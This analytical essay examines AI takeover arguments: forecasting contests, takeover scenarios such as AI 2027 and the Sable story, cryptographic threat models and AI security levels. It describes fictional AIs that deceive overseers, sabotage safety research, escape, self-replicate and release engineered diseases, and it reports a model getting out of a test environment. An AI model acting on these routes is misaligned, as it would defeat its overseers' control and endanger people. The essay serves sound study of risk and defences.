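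Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In the individual rankings, humans took the top four places, but bots took four of the top ten, up from one the season before.

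Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close to doing so. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, so he has an interest in the result.

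As with Leela, preparation for the particular task seems to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that in May 2026 standard models were still far behind professional forecasters on Metaculus, but that this comparison left out systems built specifically for forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them, in contests that cover much more than geopolitics. But an AI that was going to pass them would have to match them first. If trained people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should stay roughly where they are while AI improves at other things; otherwise, they should soon win by a clear margin. The small change between spring and summer 2026 fits the first possibility slightly better, but two seasons are too few to settle the question.

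These results are weaker evidence about Barak and Edelman's claim, because questions in a seasonal contest have to resolve within months, and their argument is about plans that take years. Forecasting is also only one part of planning. Unlike a forecaster, a planner can change course when events go badly, or act to make a prediction come true. An AI that forecast only as well as the professionals could still make thousands of forecasts in the time they spent on one, and use them to keep correcting its plan.

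## Why are takeover scenarios faulted both for detail and for vagueness?

When defenders say that a superintelligence would find some way to win, critics ask how. Defenders who can't answer seem to be appealing to magic. If they answer with a detailed story, with dates, companies and a virus, critics object that it reads like science fiction and that nobody could know such things. These complaints are about different faults, and one argument can have both, so raising both isn't necessarily unfair, even if no answer seems good enough.

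Barnett and colleagues call the theoretical arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book vague, but they also object that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The second of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid vagueness by narrating the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the project would have lost much of its value if they had only claimed that an intelligent enough system would find a way to victory. The detail still drew criticism. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the journalist Clara Collier says that many readers, Collier included, thought at least parts of *AI 2027* felt like science fiction.

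### Why a detailed story is less likely

According to the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Each detail in a story is one more thing that has to happen. Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance whatever happens at the others. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The story will probably turn out wrong even though every step looks fairly likely. Kokotajlo accepts this, and tells Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims.

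People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail, although added detail can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events can't happen unless relations are broken off. The invasion made the break easier to imagine because it supplied a cause. The details of a takeover story can have the same effect, so readers should probably believe it less than they feel inclined to.

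The conjunction rule also means that vagueness doesn't make a claim less likely. "An AI takes over somehow" is at least as probable as any particular story of how it happens. But the vague claim needs a reason to believe it, and a story can help provide one even if it almost certainly won't come true. Critics who call the story improbable may be right, as may those who call the claim unsupported, but the two objections need separate answers.

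A sceptic's month-by-month account of the next five years, in which AI spreads slowly and people stay in charge, would also be wrong somewhere. The *AI 2027* team planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a reasonable way to find out whether critics' expectations, once written down, look any more plausible than the team's.

### Many routes to the same end

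Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that their story is likely. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it isn't a prediction, and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very improbable. They reply that many paths lead to the same destination. This can be a strong argument. Suppose there are twenty routes to a takeover, each with only a 2% chance of succeeding, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

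1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

But the routes may not be independent. Suppose that all twenty depend on one premise, which has a 20% chance of being true. If each route still has a 2% chance overall, it must have a 10% chance when the premise is true and none when it is false. The chance of a takeover is then

0.2 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 18%

Adding routes no longer raises the combined probability much. A hundred independent routes would bring it to 87%, but if they all depend on the same premise, it cannot exceed 20%.

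Real takeover stories share premises. Lawfare's review of the book says that its thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Thinking of five more ways for an AI to raise money or get into a laboratory doesn't answer any of these questions. The "many routes" defence is therefore a good reply to a critic who has found a flaw in one route, such as diamond nanotechnology, but a poor reply to Mueller or Grace, who doubt that intelligence brings so much power.

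Yudkowsky warns against this kind of arithmetic, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by giving him an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but this method can miss what passing the early stages shows about the later ones. If Trump got through the first three, that was evidence that Silver had misjudged how voters saw him, so the rest should have looked easier. People also tend to avoid probabilities above 90%, and they forget that an event may happen without passing through every stage on the list.

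Carlsmith's estimate shows how sensitive such products are to their inputs. He multiplied six probabilities, from 40% to 95%, to get his original figure of about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the five lowest would have raised the result to about 12%. He did try to avoid the fallacy by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true.

A shared cause can make a bigger difference. Return to the story with ten steps, and suppose there is a 70% chance that the world is an easy one for a hostile AI, where each step has a 95% chance. Otherwise the world is a hard one, where each step has a 45% chance. Taken alone, each step still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all ten is now

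0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 42%

instead of 11%. (These figures, like the others in the examples, are invented.) So shared causes make a long chain more likely than simple multiplication suggests, and make a long list of alternatives less likely to contain a success. Critics who multiply steps and defenders who count routes both help their own case by ignoring them.

### What is a scenario for?

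A takeover scenario can be a bad forecast and still be useful. Its purpose may be to show that a path to takeover exists, predict what will happen, expose the assumptions behind a belief, or help people find defences, and readers should judge it by that purpose. A scenario meant to show that a path exists can be improbable, but it can't leave out the difficult steps, while a forecast has to match what actually happens.

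Critics sometimes ignore the difference. El Louadi treats the book and *AI 2027* as statements of the same claim, that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Yet *AI 2027* has a second ending in which people stay in control. Its team also said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

People argue most about three stories published in 2025. The third, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, is by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who presented it as a disturbing possibility, not a prediction.

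| Scenario | Main job | Step with the least explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Sable story | Showing that a path exists | Sable becomes superintelligent |
| *AI 2027* | Forecasting | An AI redesigns its own mind and becomes far cleverer |
| Clymer's story | Showing that a path exists, as a warning | The AI's biological weapons work as planned against most of humanity |

In the Sable story, a company called Galvanic sets a new model to work on a large set of mathematics problems, and the model escapes and later causes a pandemic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable abilities that the most powerful models of the time lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. This is legitimate in a story about the near future, but Sable's rise to superintelligence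 is harder to accept. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, in the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence.

They compare such a leap to the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. But the bomb was sudden only to people who did not know about the years of work on the Manhattan Project. The comparison supports the idea that a great change can come without public warning, but hardly that it can come without a great deal of work.

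*AI 2027* is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of its research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. Agent-4 has goals that its makers did not intend, and it quietly sabotages research that might reveal them. OpenBrain finds strong hints of this, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then comes to understand its own workings and tidies them up, as a programmer might with messy code, which produces the much more intelligent Agent-5.

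According to the scenario, Agent-4 would choose this project because people would find the work hard to follow and because it needs a lot of thinking but relatively few computers. Neither reason shows that a mind of this kind can be tidied up, or that tidying it would make it much cleverer. The team is more specific about how Chinese spies steal an earlier model, giving the number of servers involved and the size of the pieces. They acknowledge that the scenario becomes less detailed once the AI overtakes people, and compare guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

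So the same scenario can describe early events in detail and appeal to unspecified powers for later ones. This is hard to avoid, for the reason Campbell gave Vinge. But it means that readers can't count the realism of the early chapters as support for the late ones.

The three stories also share so many steps that they are closer to one route than to three. In each, an AI with the wrong goals deceives its overseers and uses an engineered disease against humanity (in *AI 2027*, this use of disease comes in the darker ending). Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the supplement, that critics could easily find implausible details in any story they told, and that Sable's route is an arbitrary choice among many. That is a fair defence of the details, but it doesn't cover a step that nearly every version needs.

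### Assumptions and defences

Stories are often better at exposing assumptions than at predicting. Kokotajlo tells Collier that writing out a possibility in full sometimes makes it more plausible, because each step makes sense, and sometimes less plausible, because the plot has holes that nobody can fix. He also thinks people who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress often misunderstand one another until each tells a story.

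In *AI 2027*, for example, the later AIs think in long lists of numbers that people can't read. The team expected this method to become worthwhile by about April 2027, but acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English. In that case, they wrote, people would notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Readers can therefore watch for AIs that think in unreadable numbers, and AI companies can avoid building them.

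*AI 2027* also assumed that OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. Its follow-up story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), therefore gives OpenBrain two competitors that lag by one month. Such a revision is reasonable as long as the project counts its original estimate as a miss.

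The vote is probably the most useful scene in *AI 2027* for someone looking for defences, because two changed votes would have stopped the project from using Agent-4. A planner can ask what evidence would have changed those votes and who should have been present. The think tank CFG built the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* mainly for this kind of use, and chose them for their relevance to policymakers rather than their likelihood.

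By the earlier arithmetic, blocking one of twenty independent routes only reduces the chance of a takeover from 33% to 32%. If all the routes depend on one premise, halving the chance of that premise from 20% to 10% halves the danger. This suggests looking for defences that remove a step common to most plots, such as an AI's ability to deceive its monitors. Such a defence could reduce the danger a great deal, while a precaution that fits only one plot does little.

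### How have the dated scenarios fared?

Kokotajlo had posted an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader could mistake the 2021 scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

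An outside evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), extracted 35 predictions for the first three years and rated 19 of them as completely correct. The share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the ratings, relied mostly on intuition, and counted loose statements such as "the hype is building" as predictions, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the record is impressive, because most people in 2021 expected nothing like the years that followed and Kokotajlo never offered the story as a set of firm predictions.

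Kokotajlo's technical predictions were generally more accurate than his predictions about society, and the grader had the same impression. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that training a single model would cost more than $100 million, that companies would get better answers by letting models work for longer, and that America would restrict chip exports to China, though he expected the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022. He was wrong about how fast companies would build chip factories. He also expected AI propaganda to become so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using largely separate technology. He tells Collier that he "basically missed this", but adds that the effect of covert propaganda is very hard to measure.

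Kokotajlo denies that he generally overestimates how fast AI changes the world. He points out that he predicted no self-driving cars and that even more people use chatbots than he expected. That seems fair, but his prediction about propaganda is among his clearest failures. Of his predictions, it came closest to describing the powers in a takeover story, because it concerned what AI would let someone do to other people.

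*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains more numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its first year with events:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by the middle of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
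| A leading company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |

The AI Futures Project estimated that, overall, measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. It found that most of its predictions without numbers were on pace, though some of these were easy. It acknowledges that its description of how companies train chatbots was already true when it was published.

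The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, but the grades don't look generous. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75% in February instead of 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered a weaker indicator of progress. Even numerical forecasts can be ambiguous to grade. The length of coding task that AIs could finish was growing slightly faster than one version of the forecast but at only two-thirds the speed of another. The two versions differ because the graph that the team first published contained an error.

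Kokotajlo and Lifland's own expectations moved a good deal. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to an earlier date, mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

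After METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress, Lifland and colleagues calculated in their November update that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which this speedup drives the rest of the plot. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AIs will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

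This is a success for the scenario, but it raises doubts about its authors' methods. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The scenario did better than the more careful model they had built since, perhaps because it contained an insight the model lost, or perhaps by luck. The lead also depends heavily on METR's figure, which has a wide range. At the low end, the lead would be much smaller and might disappear.

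### From the early steps to the later ones

Collier asks Kokotajlo how much his record should persuade people of the rest of *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answers. The ten-step story helps show why the answer is hard to pin down. If the steps are independent and the first five have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true rises from 11% to 33%, but only because fewer steps are left to fail. If the steps have a shared cause, as in the example with easy and hard worlds, the five successes also make the later steps more likely. It is then almost certain that the world is an easy one, and the chance of the remaining five steps rises to about 77%.

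The successes of *AI 2027* therefore support its later steps only as far as both have the same causes. If AI is speeding up research sooner than nearly anyone expected, that is good evidence for the next step, in which AIs speed it up further. It is weaker evidence that Agent-4 would acquire goals of its own, and weaker still that it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. *AI 2027* reached its early predictions largely by extending trends in computing power and test scores. No such trend exists for takeovers, and the team wrote in 2025 that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards.

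How strongly evidence supports a scenario also depends on what rival views predict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable too, so rising test scores barely favour *AI 2027* over their view. The speed-up in research distinguishes the two views better, but it is little evidence of how much power people will give AI.

*AI 2027* makes some predictions about the near future that bear on this more directly. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model could probably break into servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and survive there without help, though nobody knows how well it would do over several weeks. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model could break into servers. Evaluators could test the rest on a sealed network with skilled defenders hunting for the copies. How long the copies lasted would be better evidence about power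 than another year of accurate revenue forecasts.

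## Is a very strong adversary a forecast or an engineering assumption?

Someone who doubts that an AI like Agent-4 could defeat its overseers may still want overseers who could cope with it. Security engineers regularly plan for attackers stronger than any they expect to meet, and doing so doesn't require them to believe in omnipotence. Some defenders of the risk argument say they do the same, imagining an AI that can do almost anything in order to find weak designs, whether or not such an AI will ever exist. That is a good defence of their engineering advice, but it doesn't support their predictions.

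### What cryptographers assume

A threat model is a designer's set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. One of the oldest comes from the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. Under the best known of them, a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system, as long as the key remains secret (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, 2023).

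The American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949), he called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an enemy will probably learn how the system works eventually. He gave a reason for designing ciphers this way, that it is safe, as well as a forecast about enemies. If the forecast is wrong, the designer has lost very little.

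Computer networks needed a different model. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Dolev and Yao imagined a saboteur who can obtain any message on the network, alter it, resend it, and start a conversation with anyone. But the saboteur can't break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of encryption keys.

Even so, the saboteur can read a secret message without breaking the cipher. Suppose Alice encrypts a message so that only Bob can read it, and writes her name on the outside. Bob's computer confirms receipt by encrypting the same message for whoever is named on the outside and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and sends it on. Bob's computer then sends the saboteur a copy that they can decrypt. Dolev and Yao proved that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text makes the exchange secure against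 everything their saboteur can do. Adding another layer of encryption to this repaired version makes it breakable again.

The saboteur is very strong but far from omnipotent, and these limits make the model useful. If the saboteur could also break the encryption, both versions would fail and we could not use the model to show that one was better. The limits may also be wrong. Gruss gives the example of side channels in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*. A side channel, such as the time a computer takes to encrypt something, can reveal a key even when the mathematics is sound.

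One method puts no limit on the attacker's computing power. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by a random amount, which the key specifies. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QKD. The key SGL turns it back into YES, but the key DKF turns it into NAY. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible keys, one for every three-letter message, so an eavesdropper who tries them all gets every three-letter message and no new evidence about which one was sent. Shannon called this perfect secrecy, because intercepting the message doesn't change the probabilities the eavesdropper assigns to what it says.

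A large number of keys does not make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that an enciphered message of about 30 letters of ordinary English usually has only one plausible solution. The one-time pad avoids this by using a random key as long as the message, and using it only once, but somebody still has to deliver the key and guard it. A superintelligence with unlimited computers could not decipher the message without the key. It might get the key by bribing the courier, whereas an omnipotent one could take it directly.

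### A design claim and a forecast

Threat models make it possible to separate two statements that people often run together:

- Design claim: this design is safe against every attacker in class A.
- Forecast: an attacker in class A will probably appear.

A design claim can be true even if no attacker in class A ever exists, and people can test it now, because one successful attack by a method available to class A refutes it. HAWK's designers, for example, wanted it to resist quantum computers far larger than any that existed, and an AI using ordinary computers showed that it was weaker than they thought. The complaint that claims about superintelligence are unfalsifiable therefore doesn't apply to a design claim that specifies class A.

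But a design claim is not evidence for the forecast, just as proof that a safe can withstand a drill is not evidence of how many burglars own drills.

Whether anyone needs the forecast depends on how much it costs to design against a strong adversary. Suppose an attack would cost a company $100 million and a precaution would certainly prevent it. If the precaution costs $10,000, it is worth buying as long as the chance of an attack is above one in 10,000, and few people would bother to estimate the chance more exactly. If it costs $20 million, the chance has to be above 20%, and the company needs a careful forecast.

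Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which would mean giving up more than almost any other proposed precaution. The loss they fear is so large that even a modest probability of it might justify the halt, but they still have to argue for that probability, because rules of good engineering can't establish it.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky has also proposed a design rule that openly assumes omnipotence. *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky and others, 2016) asks programmers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be a disaster, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power. The article compares them to NASA engineers who, on discovering that a certain alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode,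 would fix the program without asking when the planets will next line up.

Under this rule, the article recommends an AI that detects its own new abilities and suspends itself until somebody approves them. Programmers who plan instead to watch the AI and press a pause button if it gains unexpected abilities are assuming that they can react in time. The article also recommends listing the kinds of plan an AI may use, rather than the kinds it may not, so that plans nobody thought of are forbidden by default. Precautions that depend on an AI's real limits, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, are the second line of defence.

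An AI passes the test only if it would not misuse unlimited power. The test doesn't predict that any AI will be omnipotent, so Mueller's complaint about an omnipotence leap would not apply to it. It also differs from an ordinary threat model. Since no barrier could hold an omnipotent AI, the test evaluates the AI's goals and how it responds to new options.

Nobody can run the test, so engineers would have to work out the answer from the design. But companies now train their models instead of writing out rules for them, and nobody can say for certain what a trained model would do with powers unlike anything in its training. The article also counts a lack of assurance as a failure, so every current model fails, and most people probably would too. A test that every model fails can't help an engineer choose between two of them, although the specific advice about approval and permitted plans still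 can.

A commenter called Paul asked beneath the Arbital article what happens when an AI system has many parts, or the world has many AIs, and only one of them becomes omniscient. He thought safety in that case was a desirable but ambitious goal, and its value seemed to him to depend on whether such large differences in power were likely. He also thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a difference was safe. Someone replied that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of the others and shut down safely. Another reader then pointed out that Paul had only called the scenario unlikely, not safe. Paul wanted a forecast before deciding whether to take the precaution, while the person who replied thought a good design should not need one.

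### From removing assumptions to expecting attackers

The omnipotence test comes from a way of thinking that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised. In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), he recalls a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. A friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anybody he named.

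Yudkowsky thinks this kind of imagination is only the easier half of the skill. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) argues this through a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. Coral answers that an attacker who can read the file can probably read the key too. Hiding seven keys would hardly help, because one flaw might expose them all. She would rather store only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the original, so that the system no longer depends on keeping the file hidden. Coral calls Amber's approach "ordinary paranoia" and says the deeper skill is to remove assumptions instead of guessing which attacks will come.

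So far this is advice about design. It becomes a forecast when Coral says that people without this mindset always fail to secure a complex system, and that having it gives them a chance of lasting longer than 24 hours. On the internet, this exaggerates something true, because criminals are already there, constantly scanning for badly protected devices. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AIs that look for ways to harm their makers, so anyone who applies Coral's confidence to AI needs separate evidence that such AIs will appear.

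Coral makes a similar jump when she discusses an AI that would hurt people if it gained "total cosmic powers in one millisecond". She says its makers have built something that is in some sense trying to hurt them and fails only because it isn't able to. This doesn't follow. A program that finds the quickest route through a city might clear every other car off the road if it could bring about any outcome at all. It therefore fails the omnipotence test, but it only compares routes and isn't searching for a way to remove other drivers. Coral could reply that its makers should restrict it to routes on purpose instead of relying on luck. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't show that the program is trying to hurt anyone.

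### The price of an unbeatable enemy

In *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made fun of security papers whose villains have "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers". He divided real attackers into the Mossad and everyone else. A good password and common sense will usually stop everyone else. He joked that even magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, wouldn't stop the Mossad. He complained that researchers were neglecting the dull problem of helping people choose passwords they could remember.

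The jokes rest on two serious objections. Designers learn nothing from assuming an enemy that always wins, because every design does equally badly against it. Designers who focus on extraordinary attackers also have less attention left for ordinary ones. Schneier, who had praised the security mindset two years earlier, warned in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) that worst-case thinking brings "a certain blindness".

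Designing for too strong an attacker can also make a product worse. Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) observe that most research on anonymous communication assumes an attacker who can watch the whole network, and that designers who consider only this attacker may miss sensible trade-offs between security and usefulness. Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit, makes such a trade-off. Its designers openly chose not to defend against an attacker who sees everything, because that would have meant delaying messages or sending a lot of dummy traffic. Tor is therefore fast enough for everyday browsing, which attracts many users, and having many users helps hide each one.

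Mickens is less convincing about the odd constraints. Dolev and Yao did not let their saboteur break ciphers because they wanted to study mistakes in how people use them, and the trick with the labels shows that those mistakes are real. Mickens's division of attackers into two kinds is also too simple, because professional criminals are more dangerous than he allows and powerful tools can become cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organisation, mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

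### Is a trained model an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to the whole comparison with computer security. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023), he argues that people who train an AI to have good values usually face no intelligent opponent searching for flaws in their method. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will learn to use the other 1%, and soon it will block almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, nothing adapts to defeat it, so Pope considers it very close to a full solution.

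Pope accepts that AI companies have adversaries, such as users who try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, but he says the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself. He thinks it would be a mistake to demand an AI that no input could corrupt, because extreme pain or hunger could make any person behave badly. He cares whether an AI, like a decent person, tries to avoid such situations. He mocks the security mindset by imagining a parenting book based on it, which would teach parents to guarantee that their children have exactly the goals the parents intend.

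Coral had already given the best reply, which is that the danger comes from the search more than from any adversary. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input has this chance of being one of them:

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

If tested on a billion random inputs a second, the program would not fail before the end of the universe, but someone who understands it and looks for an input that makes it fail may find one quickly. Training is also a search, for whatever behaviour earns the most reward. When a program learned to ride a bicycle in circles, its training found the flaw in its scoring without any intent to cheat.

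This shows that training can find loopholes without an enemy, but not that it will produce one. The bicycle program, for example, wasn't an enemy. Pope allows that a bad enough failure would create a hostile AI, but he says such an AI can't go back and interfere with the research that might have prevented it. He and Yudkowsky both want to avoid making hostile AIs, but they disagree about how hard that is.

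Pope's figure of 99% also depends on a view about power. If companies train 100 AIs by his method, and each has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad AI is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The method is nearly as good as he says if the other 99 AIs and their users can contain the bad one, but it's far from good enough if one AI can overpower everyone. So even if we have an argument that the AI won't be an adversary by default, we still need to estimate what it could do if it became one.

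### Planning for measured abilities

Other industries plan for a strong but limited attacker. Regulators of nuclear power stations use a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers that a station's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The American version includes well-trained, armed people who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. It leaves wars with foreign states to the government. Inspectors can then stage mock attacks to test whether a station meets the standard, and critics can argue that the standard is too low.

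RAND did something similar for the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its maker's restrictions. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels, one for each class.

| Level | Attacks a system at this level can probably stop | Typical attackers |
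|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individual hackers |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The same few states, making a rare and very costly effort |

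At SL3, RAND tells designers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. It also assumes that states know methods of attack that outside experts have never seen. This resembles the argument that a superintelligence would find some way to win, but RAND's assumption has historical support, since people have often discovered states' methods only years after their first use. But the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weakest, so forecasts about an attacker stronger than any state should be even less certain.

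Protection against the strongest attackers is also expensive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels from weights to the research ideas behind them, which a thief might pick up from a short conversation. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. The paper makes design claims about the protection a given idea would need against a given class of attacker. It leaves forecasts to others, and leaves companies to decide which ideas are worth that protection.

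RAND's scale stops at the strongest human institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who have a state's infrastructure and whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" them. Neither the standard nor RAND's scale has a level for an AI that is better at hacking than any state. Adding one would require specifying what such an AI could not do.

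AI companies' safety frameworks assess how capable a model is, as well as how capable a thief might be. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023. A framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger protections once a model reaches them. The company can act before it is sure that a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. Taking this precaution doesn't require assuming that a model has unlimited power.

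Thresholds cover only the abilities that a company chooses to track. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in an April 2025 revision, about a year before researchers reported that AI had out-persuaded elite debaters. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Measurements also go out of date. Engineers usually allow for this with a safety margin, such as building a bridge to carry several times the expected load. If an AI's relevant ability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, a fourfold margin would last a little over seven months, so a company that tests its models once a year would need a larger margin or more frequent tests. Time horizons don't measure how dangerous an attacker is, so the relevant ability could grow at a quite different rate.

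Measuring dangerous abilities can also be dangerous. To learn how well a model can hack, testers have to make it search for ways to break into computers, which is the kind of search that programmers should never run according to the omnipotence test. In the Hugging Face incident, only the test environment held OpenAI's model back, and the model got out. Companies can't set thresholds for hacking without tests like this one. But the people who build the test environment should assume that the model is considerably better at hacking than they expect, because they don't yet know how good it is.
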